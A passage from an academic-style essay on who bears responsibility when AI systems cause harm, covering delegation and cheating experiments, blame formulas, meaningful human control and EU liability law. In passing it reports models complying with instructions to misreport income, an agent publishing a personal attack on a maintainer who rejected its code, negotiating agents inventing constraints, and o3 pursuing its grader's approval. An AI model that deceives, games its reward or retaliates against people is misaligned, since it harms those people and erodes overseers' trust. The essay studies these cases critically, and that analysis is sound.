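Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that many people pass up a dishonest profit because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen by others, as dishonest. To cheat with explicit rules, a participant has to write an instruction to lie, such as "if I roll a 1, report a 6". Turning a dial towards profit produces the same false report, but the participant never has to state the lie and can think of it as the program's way of reaching the goal. Honesty fell more with explicit rules than the researchers had expected, which suggests that handing over the task makes some people less honest even when they have to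 spell out the lie.

Part of the drop may come from how the researchers counted honesty. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so people who set the dial at random would have seemed honest 14% of the time, close to the actual figure. But the number of options can't explain the whole pattern. Only one of the 46,656 possible sets of rules was honest, and about three-quarters of the people who wrote rules chose it. The explanation based on moral discomfort has less support, because the researchers asked participants about feelings such as guilt and found no clear pattern in the answers.

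Choosing a vague goal did not make these participants less responsible. The rolls were fixed, so the only way to earn more than 35 cents was to report false numbers. Anyone who understood the task could work this out, so asking for more profit amounted to asking for false reports. Companies usually have honest ways to make more money, so a manager who tells a pricing model to maximise revenue hasn't asked it to break the law. She is wilfully ignorant if she suspects that it is breaking the law and avoids checking.

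### Whether the agent obeys

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human agent and one for a chatbot. The writers said they had asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines. The researchers then paid another 975 people to act as agents and follow the instructions. When told to cheat fully, human agents fully complied about 40% of the time. Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time.

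The researchers repeated the test with a 35% tax, paid to the Red Cross, on money that people had earned by sorting numbers. This time people asked for slightly more cheating from machines, telling them on average to declare 83% of the income, compared with 85% for human agents. When told to declare nothing, human agents obeyed 26% of the time and machines 61%, but 35% of each declared everything. The remaining humans often compromised by declaring part of the income, which machines hardly ever did.

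All four models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones. The right instruction made a large difference, and the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message. General reminders about fairness and integrity did less to stop the newer models.

A person who wants help with a fraud usually has to find someone willing or deceive someone who isn't. If a model complies more readily than a person would, refusals will stop fewer frauds. The person who gives the instruction is no less to blame when a model carries it out.

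People can also get dishonest results by choosing an agent with a record of dishonesty. In a further study by Köbis and colleagues, participants saw agents' past reports and then picked one. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. A company that buys whichever model produced the best figures for other customers, without asking how, may be doing something similar.

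### Skipping the explanation

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied whether people would choose to learn why an AI system had made a prediction or prefer not to know. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, they decided how to allocate a real, interest-free $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. The AI had classified one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. Chan (2025), in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, planned for 2,500 participants. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, some received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar only if the loan was repaid.

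About 80% of participants chose to see the risk predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, especially when told that it might involve race and gender. When Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details, such as whether a phone number was odd or even, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared, so the participants with this bonus were probably not avoiding the explanation just to save time.

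When an explanation revealed that the AI had counted race and gender against a borrower, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to share the money equally. Some of those who avoided the explanation may have expected it to change their decision. Someone who didn't care about discrimination could have read it and taken the bonus anyway, so the people with the most reason to avoid it were those who cared a little, like the hospital manager who would have felt obliged to stop.

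But most people who skip an explanation probably aren't wilfully ignorant. The bonus made a difference of only about nine points, and roughly half of all participants didn't look. In a second experiment, where fairness was not at stake, people predicted whether a borrower had repaid a loan. The AI had labelled the borrower high risk, perhaps because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent the gap studying for a professional certificate. This made an explanation more useful, because it could show whether the AI had relied on the gap, in which case they should discount its label. Yet the amount they would pay for an explanation fell by 25.6%, whereas it rose by 23.7% when Chan guided them through the reasoning. These people were at most negligent, because they didn't realise that the explanation would help them.

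### How observers divide the blame

Chan also let participants punish others who had made a selfish decision. Participants could take up to $10 from the decision maker's bonus, paying one cent for each dollar they took. Some decision makers knew that the AI took race into account, some didn't know, and some could have found out but chose not to. Altiorem reports that penalties were 51% higher for those who chose not to know, but doesn't say which group they were compared with. If it was the people who simply didn't know, participants judged wilful ignorance more harshly than ordinary ignorance. If it was the people who knew, participants judged wilful ignorance more harshly than knowledge, which even the courts don't do. Because punishing cost so little, the penalties are also weak evidence of how much people would sacrifice to hold someone to account.

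Observers may be more lenient towards people when they can blame a machine. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers, in which some read about an AI agent presented as an employee. These managers assigned 9 percentage points less accountability for errors to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. They also found 18% fewer errors. Describing software as an employee can't change who is responsible for its mistakes, so if a model can't be blamed, the managers misplaced the blame they shifted to it.

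### Opinions about blame, and blame itself

Whether someone is responsible doesn't depend on whether observers think so. Rubel and colleagues quote the philosopher Marina Oshana, who argues that we should blame people because they are responsible, and that blame doesn't make them so. The BCG result therefore doesn't show that calling software an employee creates a responsibility gap, and Chan's penalties don't prove that wilful ignorance is as bad as knowledge.

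People's beliefs about responsibility can still affect what they do. The managers who put more blame on the AI also missed more errors, perhaps because they thought checking was less their job. If so, the belief made them worse at a duty they still had, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call an active responsibility gap.

Experiments can also provide facts that a moral theory needs. Wieland, in *Responsibility for strategic ignorance*, asks whether people who avoid information in laboratory games are blameworthy, and bases the answer on how much moral concern they have. Chan's comparison with phone numbers is evidence about that concern, because it suggests that some people skipped the explanation to avoid facing possible discrimination, but it doesn't establish how much concern they ought to have had. Likewise, Köbis and colleagues show that people cheat more when they can give vague instructions,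 but showing that a vague instruction is no excuse takes a separate argument.

It is hard to know how far these results apply to companies, where much more is at stake. A participant in the die-roll task could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, and the cheating hurt no one in particular. Köbis and colleagues point out that cheating in such tasks predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices, and that behaviour in the tax game resembles that of real taxpayers. People's general willingness to cheat therefore plausibly carries over to companies, though the particular figures probably don't. An executive has more to gain from a fraud, but may also fear prison or care about the victims, and we can't tell from the experiments which would matter more.

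Unlike employees in a company, people in the experiments had no boss and no chance to collude. A director can set a sales target, a manager can turn it into a goal for a model, and an engineer can choose the training data, and each may suspect a problem that none of them mentions. Delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, as Köbis and colleagues note, but that evidence may be only a target and a dial setting. Sarch argues that people can be culpable for keeping their colleagues ignorant as well as themselves. When employees culpably block information inside a company, he thinks the law can treat the company as if it had known.

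## Dividing responsibility among many people when facts are hidden

When a director, a manager and an engineer all contribute to a harm involving an AI model, an investigator has to decide how responsible each of them is, often without knowing what each did or how the model works. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* traces the problem of many hands to Dennis Thompson, who observed that so many officials contribute to a government policy that it is hard to tell who is morally responsible for its results. The problem can also arise before anything goes wrong, when several people need to act together and each leaves it to the others. A vendor might expect hospitals to test its X-ray model on their own scanners, while the hospitals assume the vendor has already done so.

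### How people who work with AI describe it

*No One to Blame* identifies 20 conditions under which no one can hold anyone to account for what an AI system does. It draws on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, of whom 13 had technical backgrounds, 7 legal and 7 "sociotechnical", such as research on responsible AI. The interviews lasted 48 minutes on average and came from a broader project on accountability.

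The problem of many hands takes at least four forms. Responsibility can spread across teams within an organisation, across a chain of suppliers and customers, and further as models train other models and agents start more agents. A dominant company can also set the rules that everyone else has to follow, including the rules about its own products. One engineer compared the problem to Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure, and thought an AI developer might likewise say, "I am just using someone else's component." Another said that you can trace a failure in ordinary software to line 300 of a particular file, but that with AI it is hard to blame anyone.

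The interviewees also said that many people who build or run AI systems have never come across the professional standards that apply to them, a problem none of the papers mentioned.

The researchers call the resulting lack of accountability "constitutive", meaning that it is built into the arrangement and no amount of effort will help unless the arrangement changes. Their main example is an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program. In February 2026, the agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular software library. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-seeming identity, and for over a week nobody could find out who was operating it. The researchers found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case.

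But someone was operating the agent all along and, according to the researchers, could have prevented the attack, so the gap was in what could be proved. The researchers place their conditions on a scale from problems that existing measures can solve, such as unclear roles inside a company, to problems that nothing can solve, such as a model's inability to experience punishment. That inability leaves a gap only if we needed to punish the model. The study is better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of how often no one is responsible. One researcher coded all the interviews, the counts of passages don't measure how common a condition is, and OpenClaw is an extreme case.

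### Is the AI gap just the problem of many hands?

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap in AI reduces to one of two older problems. An extended abstract with the same title, Llorca Albareda (2024), sets out the steps. The gap is supposed to arise because people lose control to a system that acts for itself, so we need to ask what kind of agent the system is. There are three possible answers:

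- It is a moral agent and can be responsible. We should then understand it in the way we understand responsible collective agents, such as companies.
- It is a moral agent but can't be responsible.
- It is not a moral agent and can't be responsible.

Llorca Albareda concludes that, on either of the last two views, the gap is the problem of many hands. AI still adds to that problem, because people now have to answer for huge databases and for the criteria used in training, and because there are so many systems in so many places.

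*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* likewise attributes responsibility gaps to fragmented institutions, not to any agency in the machine. It compares AI with the golem of Jewish legend, a clay figure that Rabbi Loew brought to life. The rabbi made the golem alone, whereas an AI system involves engineers, data curators, executives, regulators and users.

The golem also suggests a way to test the reduction to many hands. Suppose a hobbyist builds a robot lawnmower that learns from experience, collects all the data herself and tests it with great care, and it then injures a neighbour in a way no one could have foreseen. She is its only maker, but Matthias's argument about control applies to her just as it does to the elevator's manufacturer. Llorca Albareda could reply that the injury is simply an accident. That may be right, but it would answer Matthias's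 argument without reducing it to many hands. The reduction is more convincing as a description of real AI systems, which hardly ever have a single maker.

The other half of the argument depends on whether groups can be responsible. Coeckelbergh points out that "collective responsibility" can mean that each member of a group bears some responsibility, or that the group itself does, which is a much more controversial claim. A company at least has a structure for making decisions, but *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* notes that automated cars often come from networks of developers with no clear hierarchy. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that when a random collection of people all fail to act, there is no entity beyond the individuals to bear responsibility. The vendor, the hospital and the clinic that supplied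 the X-rays look more like such a collection than a company, so blaming "the group" would add nothing to blaming each of them.

Even inside one organisation, a group can reach a decision that none of its members would have made. Suppose a hospital panel will approve a model only if it is accurate, secure and affordable. Each of the three members doubts a different one of these, so all three would reject the model. But if the panel votes on each question separately, the model passes every vote by two to one and is approved. *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation* discusses a similar puzzle about a committee that awards someone tenure. It argues that when members are right to reason as individuals, the group is to blame only if some of its members are, though the outcome may still be a tragedy. In the hospital's case, we could also ask who decided that the panel should vote question by question.

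### Too many people to ask

Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people, not a shortage. On this view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. Suppose Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but that occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. The crash would not have happened without both the software and the tyres. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable, as are any testers, regulators and safety consultants who contributed.

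It isn't feasible to demand an account from everyone who contributed, and Kiener thinks that picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. But Kiener also says that people who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. If so, we can choose whom to ask without being arbitrary, provided we can tell how much each person contributed.

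Kiener and Matthias disagree less than they seem to, because Kiener is counting the people who owe the victim an explanation and Matthias is counting the people who are to blame. A crash might leave 200 of the former and none of the latter. Kiener anticipates the objection that there may still be nobody to blame, and replies that once people reliably answer for what they did, it is unclear why we would also need to blame anyone, unless their answers reveal a fault. This is plausible for harms that really were no one's fault. But a victim who hears 200 people say they did their best still needs a way to check whether this is true, and technical opacity and secrecy both make checking harder.

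### Measuring how much one act mattered

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to measure how much a particular act mattered to an outcome. They count how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If $k$ is the smallest number of changes that would do it, then

$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

If the act was not a cause of the outcome, the degree is 0. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, but if five of the others had switched sides, the vote would have been 6–5 and any remaining supporter could have reversed it. So $k$ is 5, and each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so $k$ is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The degrees are not shares of a fixed total, since those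 of the six supporters add up to 6.

This measure assumes that we know all the facts. For a person who has to act without knowing them, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility over the situations that the person thinks possible before acting, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is:

$$\text{degree of blame} = \sum_{s} \Pr(s) \times \text{degree of responsibility in } s.$$

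Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. They know that one rifle has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but they don't know which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But each thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that his rifle is live, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Chockler and Halpern use "responsibility" and "blame" more narrowly than usual. They leave out intentions and the alternatives people had, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their "degree of responsibility". That measure also gives a score of 1 to both the only voter in a 1–0 election and each voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election, although a voter in the larger election may feel much less responsible.

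### A hospital that doesn't know what its setting does

Suppose a hospital turns on a setting that automatically sends home patients with low scores from the X-ray model. The software may also contain a rule of the vendor's that does the same thing. The hospital can't see how the two interact, and thinks there are three possibilities for a patient like ours, who goes home in all of them:

| What sends the patient home | Probability | Degree of responsibility of the hospital's setting | Product |
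|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hospital's setting | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| The setting and the vendor's rule, either of which would be enough | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Only the vendor's rule | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, one change (removing the vendor's rule) would make the outcome depend on the setting, so $k$ is 1. The hospital's degree of blame is 0.20 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.45.

Now suppose the hospital runs a test before using the setting and finds that the setting does affect patients like her. This rules out the last row. The remaining probabilities rise to 2/7 and 5/7 so that they add up to 1, and the degree of blame rises to 2/7 + 5/14, or about 0.64. A more thorough inspection might show which row is correct, and the degree of blame would then be 1, 1/2 or 0.

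Before inspecting, the hospital should expect these results with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and their weighted average is again 0.45. The formula therefore gives the hospital no reason to look, even though it has a very good one: it could turn the setting off if the result was bad. A manager who avoids the test so that the figure can't rise to 1 is engaging in what Sarch calls wilful ignorance, and it would be strange to let her keep the lower figure.

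Chockler and Halpern suggest using the beliefs a person ought to have had. They describe a doctor who gives a patient with high blood pressure a drug that kills him. If the doctor has no idea that the drug is dangerous, his degree of blame is 0 based on his actual beliefs. But if the danger is well documented, a lawyer could argue that he should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure, and based on those beliefs his degree of blame is high. Suppose the hospital never opened a manual explaining that its setting usually works alone. If reading the manual would have changed the three probabilities to 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the hospital's degree of blame is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. If there was no manual and no test could have helped, it stays at 0.45. We can't get this choice from the formula, because we have to decide what the hospital should have found out before we apply it.

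An investigator may learn more after the harm than anyone could have known before it. If the vendor's records show that the setting alone sent the patient home, the setting's degree of responsibility was 1, but the hospital's degree of blame is still 0.45 because blame depends on what the hospital believed when it acted. Sometimes no one can establish what happened in a particular case. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. The neighbour catches a cold, which costs him $300. A third of the colds caught after spraying would not otherwise have happened, so they put the farmer's degree of blame at 1/3 and the damage at $100. A court could reason in the same way if the hospital's setting had raised the number of missed tumours from 20 to 30 in every thousand patients, even if no one could identify the patients it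 had harmed.

### Where a hidden purpose comes in

None of these figures depends on what the hospital wanted. Purpose enters through a separate calculation in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They define blameworthiness by comparing what a person did, $a$, with an alternative, $a'$:

$$\text{blameworthiness} = \max\big(0,\ \Pr(\text{harm if } a) - \Pr(\text{harm if } a')\big) \times \frac{N - \text{extra cost of } a'}{N}$$

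If the alternative was no more costly, the extra cost counts as zero. If there are several alternatives, we use the one that gives the highest result. Suppose that patients like ours have a 50% chance of being wrongly sent home under the automatic setting and a 10% chance if a doctor reviews every scan. The difference is 0.4. If reviews cost 20 units more and $N$ is 100, the hospital's blameworthiness is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If $N$ is 40, it is 0.2. The person judging chooses $N$, and a larger $N$ makes cost less of an excuse.

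Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately from blameworthiness. Their test is whether the person would have acted the same way if it made no difference to the outcome, much like the test that Ward and colleagues use. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. If Louis only wants Rufus's inheritance, he would plant the bomb even if it had no effect on Sibella, so he doesn't intend to kill her. If he wants them both dead, he intends both deaths. But the bomb is equally likely to kill Sibella either way, so his blameworthiness for her death, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define it, can be the same.

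Likewise, one hospital manager might turn on the automatic setting to save doctors' time, and would do so even if it didn't affect who went home. Another might turn it on to get rid of patients whose treatment would be expensive. An engineer who works out how the setting interacts with the vendor's rule can correct the probabilities in the table, but still can't tell which motive a manager had.

Hiding a project's purpose can change how likely an unwitting participant thinks it is that her work will contribute to harm. A crowd worker who had no idea that Project Maven involved air strikes would have thought it very unlikely that her labels could contribute to one, so her degree of blame would be close to zero. The same reasoning would not reduce the blame of officials who knew what the labels were for.

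Even when we know what people wanted, their intentions depend on how we describe the outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a person who diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it can reach five others. If we treat hitting the man and killing him as separate outcomes, the person intends only to hit him. If we treat them as one outcome, the person intends his death. They think the second description suits someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. A manager might similarly claim that she intended only to free beds, not to send anyone home, but she could hardly imagine one without the other.

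### What the formulas cannot settle

Under the formulas, people can be less blameworthy because someone else would have brought about the same harm. In an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, a man called Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If Jones were certain of this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula would make his blameworthiness 0, although he intended to kill Smith and did. They accept this result and point out that in real life no one can be that certain. But even a high probability would greatly reduce Jones's blameworthiness, and many people would think he deserves no such reduction.

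With enough people, this produces a separate responsibility gap. Suppose fish stocks will collapse unless nearly everyone in a fishing village cuts back. If each fisherman justifiably believes the others won't, each has very little blameworthiness, because cutting back alone would hardly help. Yet the village as a whole has a blameworthiness close to 1, because together they could have saved the fish. Companies that each sell an unsafe product because their competitors will do so anyway could make the same excuse.

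*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) first calculates the group's blameworthiness, then divides it among the members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. This is the only method that meets three requirements: the shares add up to the whole group's blame, renaming people doesn't change their shares, and someone who contributes more to the blame of every group gets a larger share. With two people, this means imagining that they change their behaviour one after the other, in each possible order, and averaging the difference each person makes.

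Suppose the hospital and the vendor could together have prevented a harm for certain. The two measures then give these results:

| How the harm came about | Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | Shapley share of blame |
|---|---|---|
| Either party's act would have been enough | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| It took both parties' acts | 1 each | 1/2 each |

Kiener would object to making the shares add up, since Carol is no less responsible for the crash just because Dan's tyres also contributed. Chockler and Halpern note that under American law, a defendant's responsibility often does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury, and the victim can often recover the full amount from whichever wrongdoer can pay. Fixed shares make sense for splitting a compensation bill between the hospital and the vendor, but less sense for assigning blame, because each may have failed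 completely in its own duty.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also keep causation, blameworthiness and intention separate, because it is unclear how to combine them. One manager may want expensive patients gone but think the setting will hardly affect them, while another means well but knows it will send many of these patients home by mistake. We can use the formulas to describe how these managers differ, but not to decide which of them is worse.

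## Proposals for keeping people answerable

Formulas for dividing blame require facts about who did what, which the hospital and the vendor may never have recorded. Some proposals therefore try to make a system less opaque before anyone uses it. Meaningful human control is a standard that addresses both technical and teleological opacity, and design publicity addresses teleological opacity. Other proposals leave the opacity in place and change how responsibility is assigned. Courts can presume facts that a victim can't prove because the model is too complex, or treat the model's conduct as intentional. People can also agree to answer for a system they don't fully understand.

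### Meaningful human control

The term comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should stay in control but not on what makes control meaningful. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a more exact form by adapting Fischer and Ravizza's theory of control. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, set out their two conditions, which apply to a system together with the people who work with it:

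- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** the system's behaviour, abilities and possible effects trace back to at least one person who designs it or interacts with it, and who has a proper moral and technical understanding of it. This includes understanding their own responsibility for it.

They illustrate tracking with a thermometer, whose mercury should move when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. The X-ray model is like a thermometer that reacts to humidity, because its output changes with a scanner mark that gives doctors no reason to change a diagnosis.

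One of the main examples is a hiring system. Applicants record answers to an employer's questions, and a model scores them on their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. Its developers trained it on current employees' interviews and annual performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, hoping to save money and make the workforce more diverse. Applicants don't see their scores, and neither they nor the employer gets an explanation of the scores.

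Teleological opacity makes it hard to tell whether this system meets the tracking condition. It might respond to the employer's wish for diversity or to the tastes of the managers who wrote the reviews. If those managers preferred people like themselves, the model could favour applicants who resemble them and so work against that wish. Developers can have the same difficulty. The late version of o3 followed what its grader rewarded, which looks the same as following the developers' reasons until the rewards and the reasons conflict.

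A system can also respond to someone's reasons without responding to the relevant ones. Volkswagen's software did what the company's managers wanted, but the relevant reasons included the public's interest in clean air. Regulators who couldn't see the software's purpose couldn't tell that it failed to respond to that interest.

Technical opacity makes the tracing condition harder to meet, because the condition requires someone to understand the system properly. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a person who fails the condition by supervising an automated car without understanding traffic rules. This suggests that the person mainly needs to know what the system is supposed to do, where it tends to go wrong and what is at stake. Requiring them to know what every weight does would rule out all large neural networks. A hospital manager who had tested the X-ray model on every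 make of scanner might meet this standard, but the employer in the hiring example fails it because they know only that the software is cheap and supposedly less biased.

The two conditions are still abstract, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that designers can work towards. The first is that the system has both technical and moral limits on its use. This extends the car industry's "operational design domain", which lists the roads, weather and other conditions in which automated driving is supposed to work. They add moral limits because a system can be capable of uses that are wrong, as a hammer can be used as a weapon. A hospital could exclude scanners on which no one had tested the X-ray model, and also forbid staff to use the model's scores to turn away expensive patients. The second property is that the people and the AI have compatible representations of the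 situation. The third is that people bear responsibility only in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system, which rules out blaming an overseer who can't switch it off. The fourth is an explicit link between what the AI does and the actions of people who know that they are morally responsible.

Critics say that meaningful human control is ill-defined and gives designers little concrete guidance. The four properties provide some guidance, but the conditions still depend on what counts as "relevant" and "proper". An employer who is allowed to decide which reasons are relevant can make almost any hiring system meet them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask how to identify the relevant person in a given situation, and the answer has to come from ethics or law.

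Even a system that meets both conditions can cause a harm for which no one is to blame. Someone may understand the X-ray model as well as anyone could reasonably ask and still not foresee how a new scanner will affect it. The standard is more useful for deciding whether to use a system. If managers use one that no one properly understands, their decision may be negligent, and we can blame them for it without tracing the model's calculations.

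### Publishing what a model is for

Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò propose design publicity, a kind of transparency that doesn't require anyone to inspect the model's inner workings. An organisation publishes the purpose of its model, how the developers turned this purpose into an objective function, and evidence of how well the model achieves the purpose.

For the risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the published account might have had three lines: the purpose was to find the patients with the greatest health needs; the developer pursued this by predicting the cost of their care; and the score predicted cost accurately for both Black and White patients. A doctor or patients' group who read the second line could have asked, without access to the software or any medical records, whether cost reflects need equally well for everyone.

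Design publicity would have done less to expose the fault in the X-ray model. Finding cancer is a good purpose, and training the model to estimate the chance of cancer is a sensible way to pursue it. The fault would have shown up only in the third part, the published results, and only if the vendor had reported them for each make of scanner as well as on average.

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò also use design publicity to justify individual decisions. They argue that if a model serves a justifiable purpose well enough, and the organisation applies it consistently, every resulting decision is justified, including those based on wrong predictions. The patient might accept this if everyone had faced the same small risk of a missed tumour. But if the risk was much higher for patients X-rayed on one make of scanner, she could fairly object that the hospital had applied the same rule to two groups for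 whom it worked very differently.

The strongest objection to design publicity is that organisations write these accounts themselves. Volkswagen advertised its cars as clean, and would presumably have said that its engine software was designed to keep them clean. An outsider with the right access can compare the stated objective function with the code and the stated performance with the results. The purpose is harder to check, because many different purposes can lead to the same code. Even an honest account would omit a goal that the model had acquired without anyone's knowledge.

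A published account is useful even when it is false, because an investigator who later obtains the company's emails can compare them with it. A manager who signed a false account has also committed a specific wrong, which is easier to prove than an unstated intention.

### Presuming what a victim cannot prove

The European Union has taken a different approach to technical opacity in its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to show that the manufacturer was at fault.

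Proving a defect and its effects can be very hard with a neural network, so the directive helps claimants. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

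Another presumption deals with technical opacity. Even with evidence from the manufacturer, a claimant may find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link because of technical or scientific complexity. If the claimant shows that whichever element is unproven is likely, the court must presume it, unless the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system's characteristics make the case hard to prove.

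Suppose our patient could sue the vendor under these rules. Her expert could blank out the scanner mark and run the model again. If the model then gave a much higher probability, that would be good evidence that the mark probably led the hospital to send her home, even if no one could trace how. The vendor would then have to show otherwise, which seems fair because it has the training data and the engineers.

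This arrangement could be unfair to a careful vendor. If the vendor can't explain its own model, it may be unable to rebut a false presumption and have to pay for a defect that never existed. The directive limits this risk by requiring the claimant to show that the defect or causal link is likely. It also gives manufacturers a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though EU countries may restrict this defence. Matthias's elevator manufacturer might try to use it, but the X-ray vendor would probably fail, since anyone could have found the problem by sorting the results by scanner.

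The directive also leaves out many people whom AI could harm. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but an applicant whom a hiring model wrongly rejected can't use it to claim for discrimination or lost wages. It applies mainly to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so it wouldn't help the patient sue the hospital for using the model carelessly.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims of that kind. It would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality. If a claimant showed that a deployer had failed in a duty of care, and met certain other conditions, the directive would have let the court presume that this failure led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a patient who wants to sue a careless hospital now depends on national law. AIhub describes the withdrawal,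 along with the delays to the AI Act, as part of a wider regulatory retreat.

Even a successful claim against the vendor wouldn't settle whether anyone was to blame. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, distinguishes being blameworthy from being morally liable for damages, or having a moral duty to compensate the victim. Because the directive doesn't require fault, a court could order the same payment from a vendor that tested its model thoroughly and from one whose manager ignored an engineer's warning.

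Presumptions can make it harder to find out who was to blame. If the vendor refuses to hand over its files, the court presumes a defect and the patient may win. But the manager's decision stays secret, and the vendor may be willing to pay compensation to keep it that way. A patient who mainly wants to know what happened would do better with a disclosure order that the vendor couldn't avoid by paying.

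### Treating a model's conduct as intentional

In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay propose letting courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to the people and companies behind the system. They point out that legal intent has never depended solely on what was in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man said his written agreement to sell his farm had been a joke. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds.

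Gervais and Nay would extend employers' liability for their employees to cover AI agents, without making AI systems legal persons. An employer is often liable when an employee injures someone in the course of their work, and can't escape liability just because the employee did something surprising. Giving an agent more freedom usually shifts more of the risk to the person who delegated the task. This is almost the reverse of Matthias's argument, in which a machine's independence reduces its owner's responsibility.

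Gervais and Nay list five factors that favour treating a system's conduct as intentional:

1. It chooses its own strategies.
2. It keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.
3. Its design leads people to rely on it.
4. Even its designers can't explain or reconstruct its behaviour.
5. It operates in a high-risk setting or among vulnerable people.

Gervais and Nay support the first two factors with experiments. In 50 trials, agents faced one failure after another, and none drifted from its assigned goal, though some stopped trying to carry it out. In a second experiment, agents that negotiated with each other sometimes used deception, such as inventing constraints. They conclude that companies can now foresee this kind of conduct. If a company tells an agent to "negotiate the best available terms" and the agent lies, the company can't plausibly claim that the lie was unforeseeable.

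*Garcia v. Character Technologies* shows how a court can reason about an AI system without asking whether it has a mind. The lawsuit alleges that a boy took his own life after becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. The chatbot's makers asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot was a neutral tool whose outputs were protected speech. In a ruling before any trial of the facts, the court let the case go ahead, focusing on how the makers had designed the chatbot and what they should have foreseen.

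Opacity is the most doubtful of the five factors. Gervais and Nay think courts may draw conclusions against a defendant who controls a system but can't explain its behaviour, or may require less proof from the victim. Both could be reasonable ways to decide who pays. But if no one can explain an output, that isn't evidence that anyone wanted it. If a court treated the late o3's pursuit of its grader's approval as OpenAI's intention, it would attribute to the company a purpose that presumably no one there had.

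Gervais and Nay could reply that they aren't describing anyone's mind. A system's conduct might count as intentional in a claim for compensation but not in a criminal trial. This makes the proposal more defensible but the word "intentional" less useful. In most of their examples, we could instead say that the harm was foreseeable and the company should have tested for it, without suggesting that someone meant it to happen.

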